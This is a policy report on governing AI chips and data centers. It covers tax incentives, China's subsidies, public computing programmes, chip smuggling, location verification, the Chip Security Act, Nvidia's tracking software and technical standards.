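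Virginia's auditors found a better return, about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar given up, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). As with factory subsidies, the result depends on how much investment would have come anyway. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to Virginia without the exemption, three times Georgia's share. Industry representatives, who have a stake in the exemption, unanimously told JLARC that letting it expire would hurt the state, News-Press NOW reports.

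The 100-megawatt example suggests why the true share may be closer to Georgia's. About two-thirds of the $3 billion cost goes on servers and network equipment. Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax on that equipment would be about $120 million, less than the value of two months' use of the chips. A developer choosing between a state with a tax break and one that could connect it to the grid a year sooner would usually take the earlier connection. Tax is more likely to decide between two sites with similar access to power. There is some evidence that cloud companies compare costs closely. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) found that in 2018 and 2019 cloud companies concentrated their data centers in a few cheap, less populated places, while companies renting space to others stayed near their customers in cities.

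Defenders of the exemptions answer that states should not tax the equipment at all. The National Taxpayers Union presents the exemptions as sound tax policy rather than subsidies. Many economists would agree that a sales tax should fall on consumers and not on what businesses buy to produce things. That is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for exempting only data centers above a certain size. The Tax Foundation, which thinks state taxes can influence location, also says the investment will happen anyway and only its location is undecided. If so, the similar breaks that 38 states offer largely cancel each other out, and most of the money goes to companies that would have built somewhere in the country regardless.

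More than ten states have paused or cancelled their tax exemptions for data centers, according to *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* (McGeever, 2026). Virginia kept its exemption but in July 2026 began taxing data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years. The 100-megawatt site would pay up to $19 million over that time, about a sixth of what it saved on its first set of equipment. If developers now avoid the states that ended or paused exemptions and build in neighbouring ones with similar power supplies, that will be better evidence that exemptions affect where they build than any survey of companies. However, new grid limits and local bans in the same years will make the comparison harder.

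### China's use of power prices and relocation

Chinese local governments use cheap electricity to influence which chips companies install and where. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that they have cut bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers using domestic chips. According to China Economic Review, the provinces include Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and the subsidies followed complaints from technology companies that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips cost more to run than Nvidia's. Both reports rely on the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

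Halving the price of electricity roughly offsets the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, which need about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's B300s for the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for B300s, using Epoch AI's multipliers. The discount does not make up for weaker software or the higher cost of building a data center with twice the power supply.

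China's central government has gone further with data centers that receive state funds. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told them to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The rule guarantees customers for Huawei, while American factory subsidies do not guarantee any for Intel. It also leaves the affected data centers with less computing power per megawatt.

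The relocation programme, called East Data, West Compute, began in 2022 and encourages new data centers in western China, where there is more land, wind and sunshine. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that western sites handle work that can wait, such as storage backup and offline analysis, while time-sensitive services stay in the east. AI training also suits the west because no user waits for each result. The programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 billion billion operations a second by 2025, according to Hanso (2025).

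China's policy has clearly changed where some data centers are built, but it has not ensured that their computing capacity gets used. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some centers in western China were running at only 20–30% of capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. At 25% use, a 100-megawatt site does as much computing as a fully used 25-megawatt one. Local officials who compete for investment can count a finished building as a success before it has customers. China is also still building at a smaller scale than the leading American company. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that was the world's largest in late 2026.

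### Public computing time

A government can also skip the question of location and give computing time directly to people who could not afford it.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | Mainly researchers and teachers based in the country | Nothing |
| EuroHPC, European Union and partner countries | Researchers, public bodies and companies, with special access for startups and small firms | Nothing for most research and for small firms' AI projects |
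| IndiaAI Mission | Indian startups, researchers, students and public bodies | About ₹65 ($0.70) per chip-hour on average |

The Indian subsidy covers up to 40% of the price. If ₹65 is the price after the full subsidy, the government pays about ₹43, or roughly $0.50, per chip-hour. In the largest known grant, Sarvam AI, a startup that builds models for Indian languages, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months with a subsidy of about ₹990 million, or ₹55 per chip-hour if it kept them all running.

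When a programme gives computing time away for free, the subsidy covers the full cost. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Its budget is €500 million, which covers buying the machine and running it for six years. If every chip were always in use, that would be about €0.40 per chip-hour, far below the $2.90 for a new B300 site, partly because the chips are slower and the government bought them in bulk. At 50% use, it would be €0.80. No comparable figure exists for NAIRR, because much of its computing time comes from existing government supercomputers and from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support to NAIRR's pilot, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits.

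It is hard to tell how much of this capacity people use, because programmes tend to announce only the number of chips available and projects approved. In India, private cloud companies own the chips, so the 38,000 that the government had announced by late 2025 are better understood as the most that users could rent than as a national cluster.

Even at full use, these programmes are small. A European startup on EuroHPC's faster application route can get up to 50,000 chip-hours, which the 100-megawatt site would use up in less than two hours. JUPITER has about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In 2023, an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full NAIRR, less than the price of one 100-megawatt site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in the large AI clusters it surveyed rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

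A public programme cannot give anyone outside the large companies a way to train a frontier model. That limit matters less for a university group that wants to test a safety method on an existing model, since the work may need only a few dozen chips for a few weeks. Such a group probably would not have bought the time at market prices, so the programme does change who can use chips.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are meant to influence where data centers are built and who gets computing time. The European Commission proposed in February 2025 to mobilise €20 billion for up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. If all five used B300s, together they would have about as much computing power as Colossus 2. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European technology policy institute interface, recommends that governments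 set separate reporting and design rules for such clusters because they use much more power per unit of space than ordinary data centers. Each gigafactory would need about 340 megawatts, so it would have to compete with private developers for grid connections.

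## Tracking chips and enforcing the rules

Malaysia's planned disclosures would show its government where advanced chips are. The United States needs the same information to enforce its export controls, but once a chip is abroad, BIS depends mainly on what exporters and buyers choose to report.

### How many chips smugglers take to China

Smuggling leaves few records, so estimates of its size vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

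Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS examined trade records from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips, including A100s and H100s, moving along regional trade routes. That figure is best read as a minimum because it covers only shipments that investigators could see. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives much larger amounts, saying that Senator Mike Rounds' office refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

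| Evidence | Amount | Chips at an assumed $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments C4ADS identified, 2022–2025 | $13.4 million | 450 |
| Eight networks cited by Senator Rounds' office | Over $800 million | Over 27,000 |
| Sales alleged in the March 2026 prosecution | $2.5 billion | Up to 83,000 |
| Think tank's estimate for 2024 | – | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

The rows may overlap, so they can't be added together. The third row probably overstates the number of chips, since a server's price also includes its other parts.

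If all 140,000 chips in the middle estimate were H100s, they would make up about 6% of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents assumed earlier for China's stock. Huawei shipped roughly three times that much computing power in the first half of 2026. Smuggling could still matter a lot to an individual developer, particularly if the chips are Blackwells, which are illegal to sell to China.

### The prosecutions

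In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports. One of them was Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, who then stepped down. A headline on Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* puts the alleged total at $2.5 billion and mentions fake servers. An earlier indictment, from November 2025, alleged that smugglers had sent chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Cases that reach court may not be typical of smuggling in general.

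The Supermicro charges quickly led Senator Elizabeth Warren and others to ask the Commerce Department to suspend and review all export licences for Nvidia chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). If the charges are true, they also show a weakness in relying on paperwork, because the people responsible for selling the servers would themselves have misreported where the servers were going.

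The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to prove diversion from sales records alone. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, more than 300 times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced along smuggling routes. But buying hardware is legal, and the figure doesn't show that any of it went to China. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, and it denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

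Lawmakers had less reason to accept that assurance after November 2026, when, according to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded. The question for export compliance is whether a chipmaker should be the only one checking its own large customers, when an independent inspector could have counted the same chips.

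### Records, customer checks and inspections

The simplest way to follow a chip is to record its serial number, owner and location at the first sale, and update the record whenever the owner or location changes. No government runs a worldwide register of this kind, but parts of one exist. BIS receives monthly reports on chips going to American-owned data centers in the five countries with new licensing rules. Alphabet tracks the location of its TPUs to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

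A register shows where chips should be, but an owner who sold some of them illegally would have no reason to update it, so BIS would also need independent evidence. Customer checks, which the remote access rule already makes more demanding, can expose a front company before a sale, but they can't detect a buyer who changes its plans afterwards.

Inspectors can compare the register with the chips in the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave between visits. They also think tracking chips from the factory is better than searching for secret data centers.

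An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips, and the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips running:

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |

At two minutes a chip, 300 checks would take ten hours. But the checks are unreliable if the operator knows the date well in advance and can arrange what the inspector will see. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this objection to the bill's "periodic" audits, and argues that some inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The alleged fake servers are a reason for inspectors to test that the chips work rather than just count boxes.

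### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification could check where chips are between in-person inspections. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. The random number prevents the chip from computing its reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied.

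A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip is usually much closer than its response time suggests, because cables rarely run in a straight line and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. An owner can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive faster than physics allows. The test is therefore good at proving that a chip is near a landmark but poor at giving its exact position.

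Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a cautious regulator might use the wider limit in the last column.

| Round trip (milliseconds) | Maximum distance by fibre (km) | Maximum distance at the speed of light (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 450 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

For example, an owner might say a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If a landmark in nearby Singapore receives a reply from the chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the island of Hainan, the closest large part of China. Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, too far for even a 10-millisecond reply.

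The test is much less useful in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. To exclude China, a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive a reply in less than 1.4 milliseconds under the fibre limit, or 0.9 under the stricter one. Each millisecond of delay from slow equipment or an indirect cable adds 100 kilometres to the fibre limit, so a data center that follows the rules could easily fail. More landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but some places will still need inspectors.

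The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says working prototypes already exist on Nvidia H100s. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). A prototype shows that a chip can respond to a landmark server, but not how often the test would raise false alarms across many countries and networks, which is more useful for a regulator to know.

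Chips that don't respond would be a bigger problem than imprecise distance estimates. If a regulator tracked a million chips and 1% were switched off or broken in a given week, it would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain. It would have to allow time for repairs and investigate clusters, such as a whole order from one buyer, before isolated cases.

The method also depends on protecting the secret key, which Scher and Thiergart call the main security problem because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Location verification doesn't show who is using a chip, so it does nothing about remote rentals.

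### What works now and what needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Several that a government could use soon need no changes to the chips:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
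| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term if they try to evade it |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research and development |

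Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but when training is rare, many of the jobs they flag will be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were training runs, and the software was 95% accurate on both kinds of job, it would find about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others. Because about half the flagged jobs would not be training, a flag would be a reasonable basis for questioning a customer but weak evidence for punishing one.

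On-chip counting would give a regulator much more direct evidence. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The blocks would deduct from an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a determined owner could defeat them.

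Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have them between about 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, a separate secure processor that companies could add to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years.

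*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, rather than trying to make it tamper-proof. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate, much as it does at a nuclear site. This seems a sensible standard for export controls too, provided BIS can respond to a broken seal by refusing the owner more chips.

### The Chip Security Act

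In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster proposed legislation to locate chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced the same month, was narrower. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to another place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill also required the department to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, which could have led to remote shut-off.

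Later drafts gave companies easier ways to comply. A 2025 U.S. House draft listed on-site audits and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms. In March 2026, shortly after the Supermicro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0. According to ZDNet Korea, this version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and it recognised some of their existing security practices. But a release from the House select committee on China described the bill as requiring location verification.

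The most detailed version is the one Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June. It lets the department choose among audits, statements from American-headquartered or other approved companies, signal-delay checks, and any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 text for the defence bill |
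|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably detect diversion | Same, but only as far as it fits the department's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | The department may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory within two years of a study, if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after a study | Optional, up to two years after a study |

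According to the June text, nothing in the bill directs the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which limits a chip to an approved area) or physical changes to chips. This wording doesn't forbid the department from requiring them under other laws, but it means the bill itself would not produce the tamper-resistant hardware that location checks need to work against a sophisticated smuggler.

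The department could keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, but wouldn't have to. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with an international treaty later. The department could also waive the bill's requirements if they unduly burdened American companies' competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before issuing a waiver.

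By November, the Senate had included a version of the Chip Security Act in its defence bill. Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the Act for the final package with minimal changes, and that it would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Senator Warren described the aim as tagging any chip that leaves the country, but an inventory could satisfy the June text without such tags.

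If the president signed the June wording in late December 2026, the department would have until late December 2027 to issue its final rule. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and companies might not have to use them until the end of 2030. The requirements would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so they would not cover chips already abroad that stayed with the same user.

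### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began its own tracking before Congress required any. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that data center operators install on their servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program collects data without being able to change anything, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays.

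Installing Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first, so a smuggler could simply decline, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia then required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to meet House committees in private, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. During audits, they would have to use it to show BIS where their chips were, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

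The software covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. These would account for at most about 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 if all were B300s, and less if many were H100s. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not given a timetable. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply.

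On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence can use cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. It does not offer this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so an auditor would have more reason to ask for a physical inspection of those chips.

Nvidia, like BIS, can enforce its requirements by withholding future chips. But it loses revenue if it catches a large customer breaking the rules. Its data would be more useful for enforcement if BIS could examine it directly and choose which sites to visit, without waiting for Nvidia to identify a problem.

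### Rewards for informants

People who work for a smuggler may know where the chips went, even if the chips aren't tracked. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. The bill would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to a successful case.

US law already allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. A $100 million transaction could therefore lead to a fine of $200 million and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. A reward that large should interest an employee of a server company or cloud provider, but only if the government can collect the fine, and a shell company with no assets in the United States may never pay.

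BIS would have 120 days to open a secure website for reports, and would have to start a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Informants would get updates every 30 days, as well as confidentiality and protection from retaliation by their employers. Those protections may be hard to enforce for an employee in Malaysia, even though that person may know more about a violation than anyone in the United States.

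Whistleblower rewards and chip tracking would work well together, because an informant can tell BIS which site to inspect and location records can help confirm the informant's account. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because governments have long experience with them.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing. Still, its decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence makes it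 hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible.

A fairer question is whether tracking works reliably at scale. Trade associations want companies to validate it "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a worldwide system without deploying it. BIS could solve this by starting with one region or one group of buyers, which the June text would allow.

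Another concern is that tracking could make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that a location feature could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Nvidia made a similar argument against kill switches in August 2025, saying there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

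Security risk is a strong argument against remote shut-off, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable data centers around the world. It is a weaker argument against location checks, because a chip that can only sign and return a number gives an attacker much less power, and outsiders can look for faults in open-source software. But any program on a server can contain a mistake, and a common requirement would put the same mistake on many servers at once. A common specification would need security testing before companies had to follow it, and nobody has clear responsibility for writing one.

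The loss of privacy depends on the method. A signal-delay check can reveal little more than a chip's general location. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, so Nvidia could see when a company was running a large training job. A foreign government might not want that information going to an American company. BIS could ask for less data, for example by having an independent auditor confirm a chip's location without passing on other information. The June text directs the Commerce Department to explain how its rules would work in countries with data protection laws or limits on sending data abroad.

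Foreign buyers may dislike being tracked even with safeguards. Townhall's contributor warns that they could switch to other suppliers' chips to avoid the cost and uncertainty, and then be hard to win back. Supporters offer these buyers something in return. Under both the 2025 bill and the June text, the Commerce Department would be asked to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A hospital in Brazil might accept location checks if they let its supplier ship without waiting for a licence. But these would only be recommendations, so buyers could be tracked without getting faster deliveries. BIS could make the offer more credible by publishing the licensing exemption at the same time as the tracking rule.

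The official cost estimate is low but leaves out most of what companies would pay. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million through 2031 and cost private companies that don't need licences less than $214 million a year. The budget law doesn't count new conditions on an export licence as private costs, so the estimate excludes what audits or tracking would cost licensed exporters, who would do most of the work. Software for chips that already report their temperature and power use may add little cost, while regular audits of hundreds of data centers could cost much more. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to analyse these costs in its first study before proposing a rule.

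## Writing technical standards for chips

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department can require a location check, but someone still has to specify what the chip sends, how a laboratory tests it and who issues the certificate. Standards bodies do this kind of work by getting competing companies and several governments to agree on one specification and one test, so that a chip certified in Germany doesn't need a second test in Japan. BIS can impose a specification on companies that depend on American chips, but it can't easily make other governments accept its certificates.

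Most standards are voluntary until a government or a large buyer requires them. The US government does this through purchasing, by requiring its agencies to use encryption products certified under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard that takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with exceptions for national security.

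An export licence can have the same effect. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, proposes keeping current controls for chips with a security certificate and tightening them for less secure ones. A chipmaker could ignore either standard and still sell at home. The Chip Security Act goes further by requiring exported chips to have some security mechanism. But it doesn't name a standard, so two chipmakers could comply with incompatible systems.

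### What could be standardised

Several bodies already write standards for parts of this problem. JEDEC covers memory chips, and IEEE, an association of engineers, covers much of computing. The Trusted Computing Group is an industry consortium for security hardware, and the Open Compute Project shares designs for data center equipment. NIST, the American measurement institute, is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS. ISO and IEC publish international standards after votes by national standards bodies.

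| What to standardise | Most suitable body | Related work in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | JEDEC for memory, IEEE for number formats | JEDEC's HBM4 memory standard, April 2025 |
| Secure identity | Trusted Computing Group | Draft specification, July 2026 |
| Registry format | NIST, then ISO/IEC | NIST workshop, January 2026 |
| Location reports | IETF, which writes internet standards | A message format with a location field, April 2025 |
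| Records of computing use | Open Compute Project | None specific; an IETF draft covers related security checks |
| Tamper resistance | ISO/IEC, with NIST for testing | Open Compute Project security requirements, January 2026 |

BIS already requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of H200-class chips bound for China. A standard method for measuring performance would let laboratories elsewhere get the same results. They would need to test real chips because memory can run faster than its standard specifies. JEDEC's HBM4 standard gives each memory stack 2,048 data lines at up to 8 gigabits a second each, or 2,048 gigabytes a second in total. Three stacks would provide 6,144 gigabytes a second, which is under BIS's limit of 6,500 for case-by-case review. But SK hynix has announced HBM4 that runs at more than 10 gigabits a second per line, and three of those stacks would exceed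 the limit.

A chip can be identified by a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a printed serial number. Nvidia already adds such a key to the H100 during manufacture. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft released for public comment, covers how a device proves its identity and what software it is running. A common standard would let a regulator check AMD's and Nvidia's chips in the same way.

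NIST is working on how companies could trace chips through the supply chain, though mainly to catch counterfeits and tampering. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where Google, Microsoft and others met chipmakers. The group of cloud companies and chipmakers planned to agree within six months on the minimum data each tracing record needs, and then run a trial. Another group wanted rules requiring every company in the supply chain to use a standard identifier. The identifier would also help BIS, because a smuggler can easily set up a company under a new name.

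Besides a chip's identity, owner and location, a record for export control might include its TPP, its user and the date of the last check. The format would also have to link a chip's parts, since a B300 contains two processor dies and several memory stacks from another company. Progress has been slow. NIST held a workshop on data standards for chip supply chains in April 2024, and it will probably hold another in spring 2027 to discuss a prototype.

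The IETF's message format has fields for latitude and longitude, but a data center chip doesn't normally have that information. In a signal-delay check, the landmark server measures the round-trip time, so a useful report would contain that time, the landmark's position and the time of the test. Each government could then calculate the chip's maximum distance from the landmark, using whatever signal speed it considered safe to assume.

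**Computing use.** In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes that chips produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size. A standard for these records would have to specify what counts as an operation and whether to include failed runs. Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have drafted the IETF's *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a format for proving that a processor and its attached graphics chips are secure, but not for measuring how much computing they do.

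**Tamper resistance.** Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes the Open Compute Project's January 2026 requirements, which cover AI chips. They require each chip to have a "root of trust", a small protected circuit that checks software before the chip runs it. The circuit must resist attackers who disturb the chip's power supply or infer its secrets from its electricity use. The European standards body ETSI released requirements for AI computing platforms in June 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

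Data center owners want this kind of security to keep intruders out, but an export regulator has to worry about the owner, who can take a chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. A chip could therefore meet a cloud company's needs and still be inadequate for export control.

### From a proposal to a certified chip

A new ISO standard begins with a three-month vote. According to ISO, a majority of the countries participating in the relevant committee must approve the proposal, and at least five must provide experts. The experts then write a draft, and national bodies comment and vote on it. ISO allows up to two years for this on its accelerated track and three on the default one. To be approved, a standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Neither the United States nor China could block a standard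 alone on a committee of 30.

After a standard is published, chipmakers must still design the feature into a product, and laboratories must test it before the chip can be certified. The table is based on the assumption that someone makes a proposal in January 2027, design then takes two years, and testing takes one year.

| Step | Accelerated track | Default track |
|---|---|---|
| Countries approve the proposal | March 2027 | March 2027 |
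| ISO publishes the standard | March 2029 | March 2030 |
| Chipmakers finish the first designs | March 2031 | March 2032 |
| Laboratories certify the first chips | March 2032 | March 2033 |

Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, so two or three generations would reach the market before the first certified chip. Companies often save time by designing from a draft standard. Even so, ISO's accelerated track would finish more than a year after the Commerce Department's likely deadline under the Chip Security Act, December 2027. The department would have to rely on an industry specification or on guidance from NIST.

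Industry groups can publish sooner, but products still take time. The Open Compute Project announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, in October 2022, and SiliconANGLE (2022) quoted an analyst who found its wide backing encouraging. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which develops the design, released version 2.1 three years later. ABI Research expected adoption to speed up in 2026, but found that none of the vendors it discussed had yet announced a specific product line with Caliptra.

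### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores secret keys and can report whether someone has changed a computer's software. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry group, published a widely used version of the TPM specification in 2003. It gained the right to submit its specifications to ISO and IEC in 2008, and the TPM specification became an international standard in May 2009. A revised edition followed in December 2015.

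Large buyers and Microsoft did much to spread the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The US Defense Department began requiring TPMs in new computers in 2007, and Microsoft required the newer version for Windows 11 in 2021, 18 years after the 2003 specification. Over two billion devices have a TPM, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years*. It also helped that several companies could make TPMs. PC makers largely rejected Pluton, Microsoft's own security chip, at first, according to Dark Reading's *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*.

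The TPM's weaknesses are relevant to AI chips. Version 1.2 could use only the SHA-1 method to make the digital fingerprints that reveal changes to software. Prado explains in *Introduction to TPM (Trusted Platform Module)* that researchers later proved SHA-1 weak. Owners couldn't fix this with a software update, because the method was built into the chip. In 2017 researchers also found that many TPMs from the German chipmaker Infineon had been generating weak keys for years. Laboratories had certified these chips, but their tests did not include the flaw.

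China promoted its own security chip with Chinese encryption methods. In response to a proposal from its Chinese members, the Trusted Computing Group later added one of those methods, SM2, to a 2020 draft of the TPM specification. This made it easier to use one standard in both markets, but it did not oblige either country to trust chips made in the other.

### The identity number of mobile phones

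Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the individual phone, and the last one catches typing errors. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, allocates blocks of numbers to manufacturers. A network reads the number when a phone connects, so an operator can refuse service to a phone that its owner has reported stolen.

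The phone identification number spread because it was part of the GSM standard from the start, and a phone was useless without a network. Blocking stolen phones took much longer. Britain made it a crime to change a phone's identification number in 2002, large American operators began sharing lists of stolen phones in 2012, and India extended its blocking system to the whole country in 2023.

Thieves found two ways around the system. Some changed the number, which is not a cryptographic secret. In 2020 Indian police found more than 13,000 phones using the same number. Others sent phones to countries whose operators did not check foreign lists. In October 2025 London's police said they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year.

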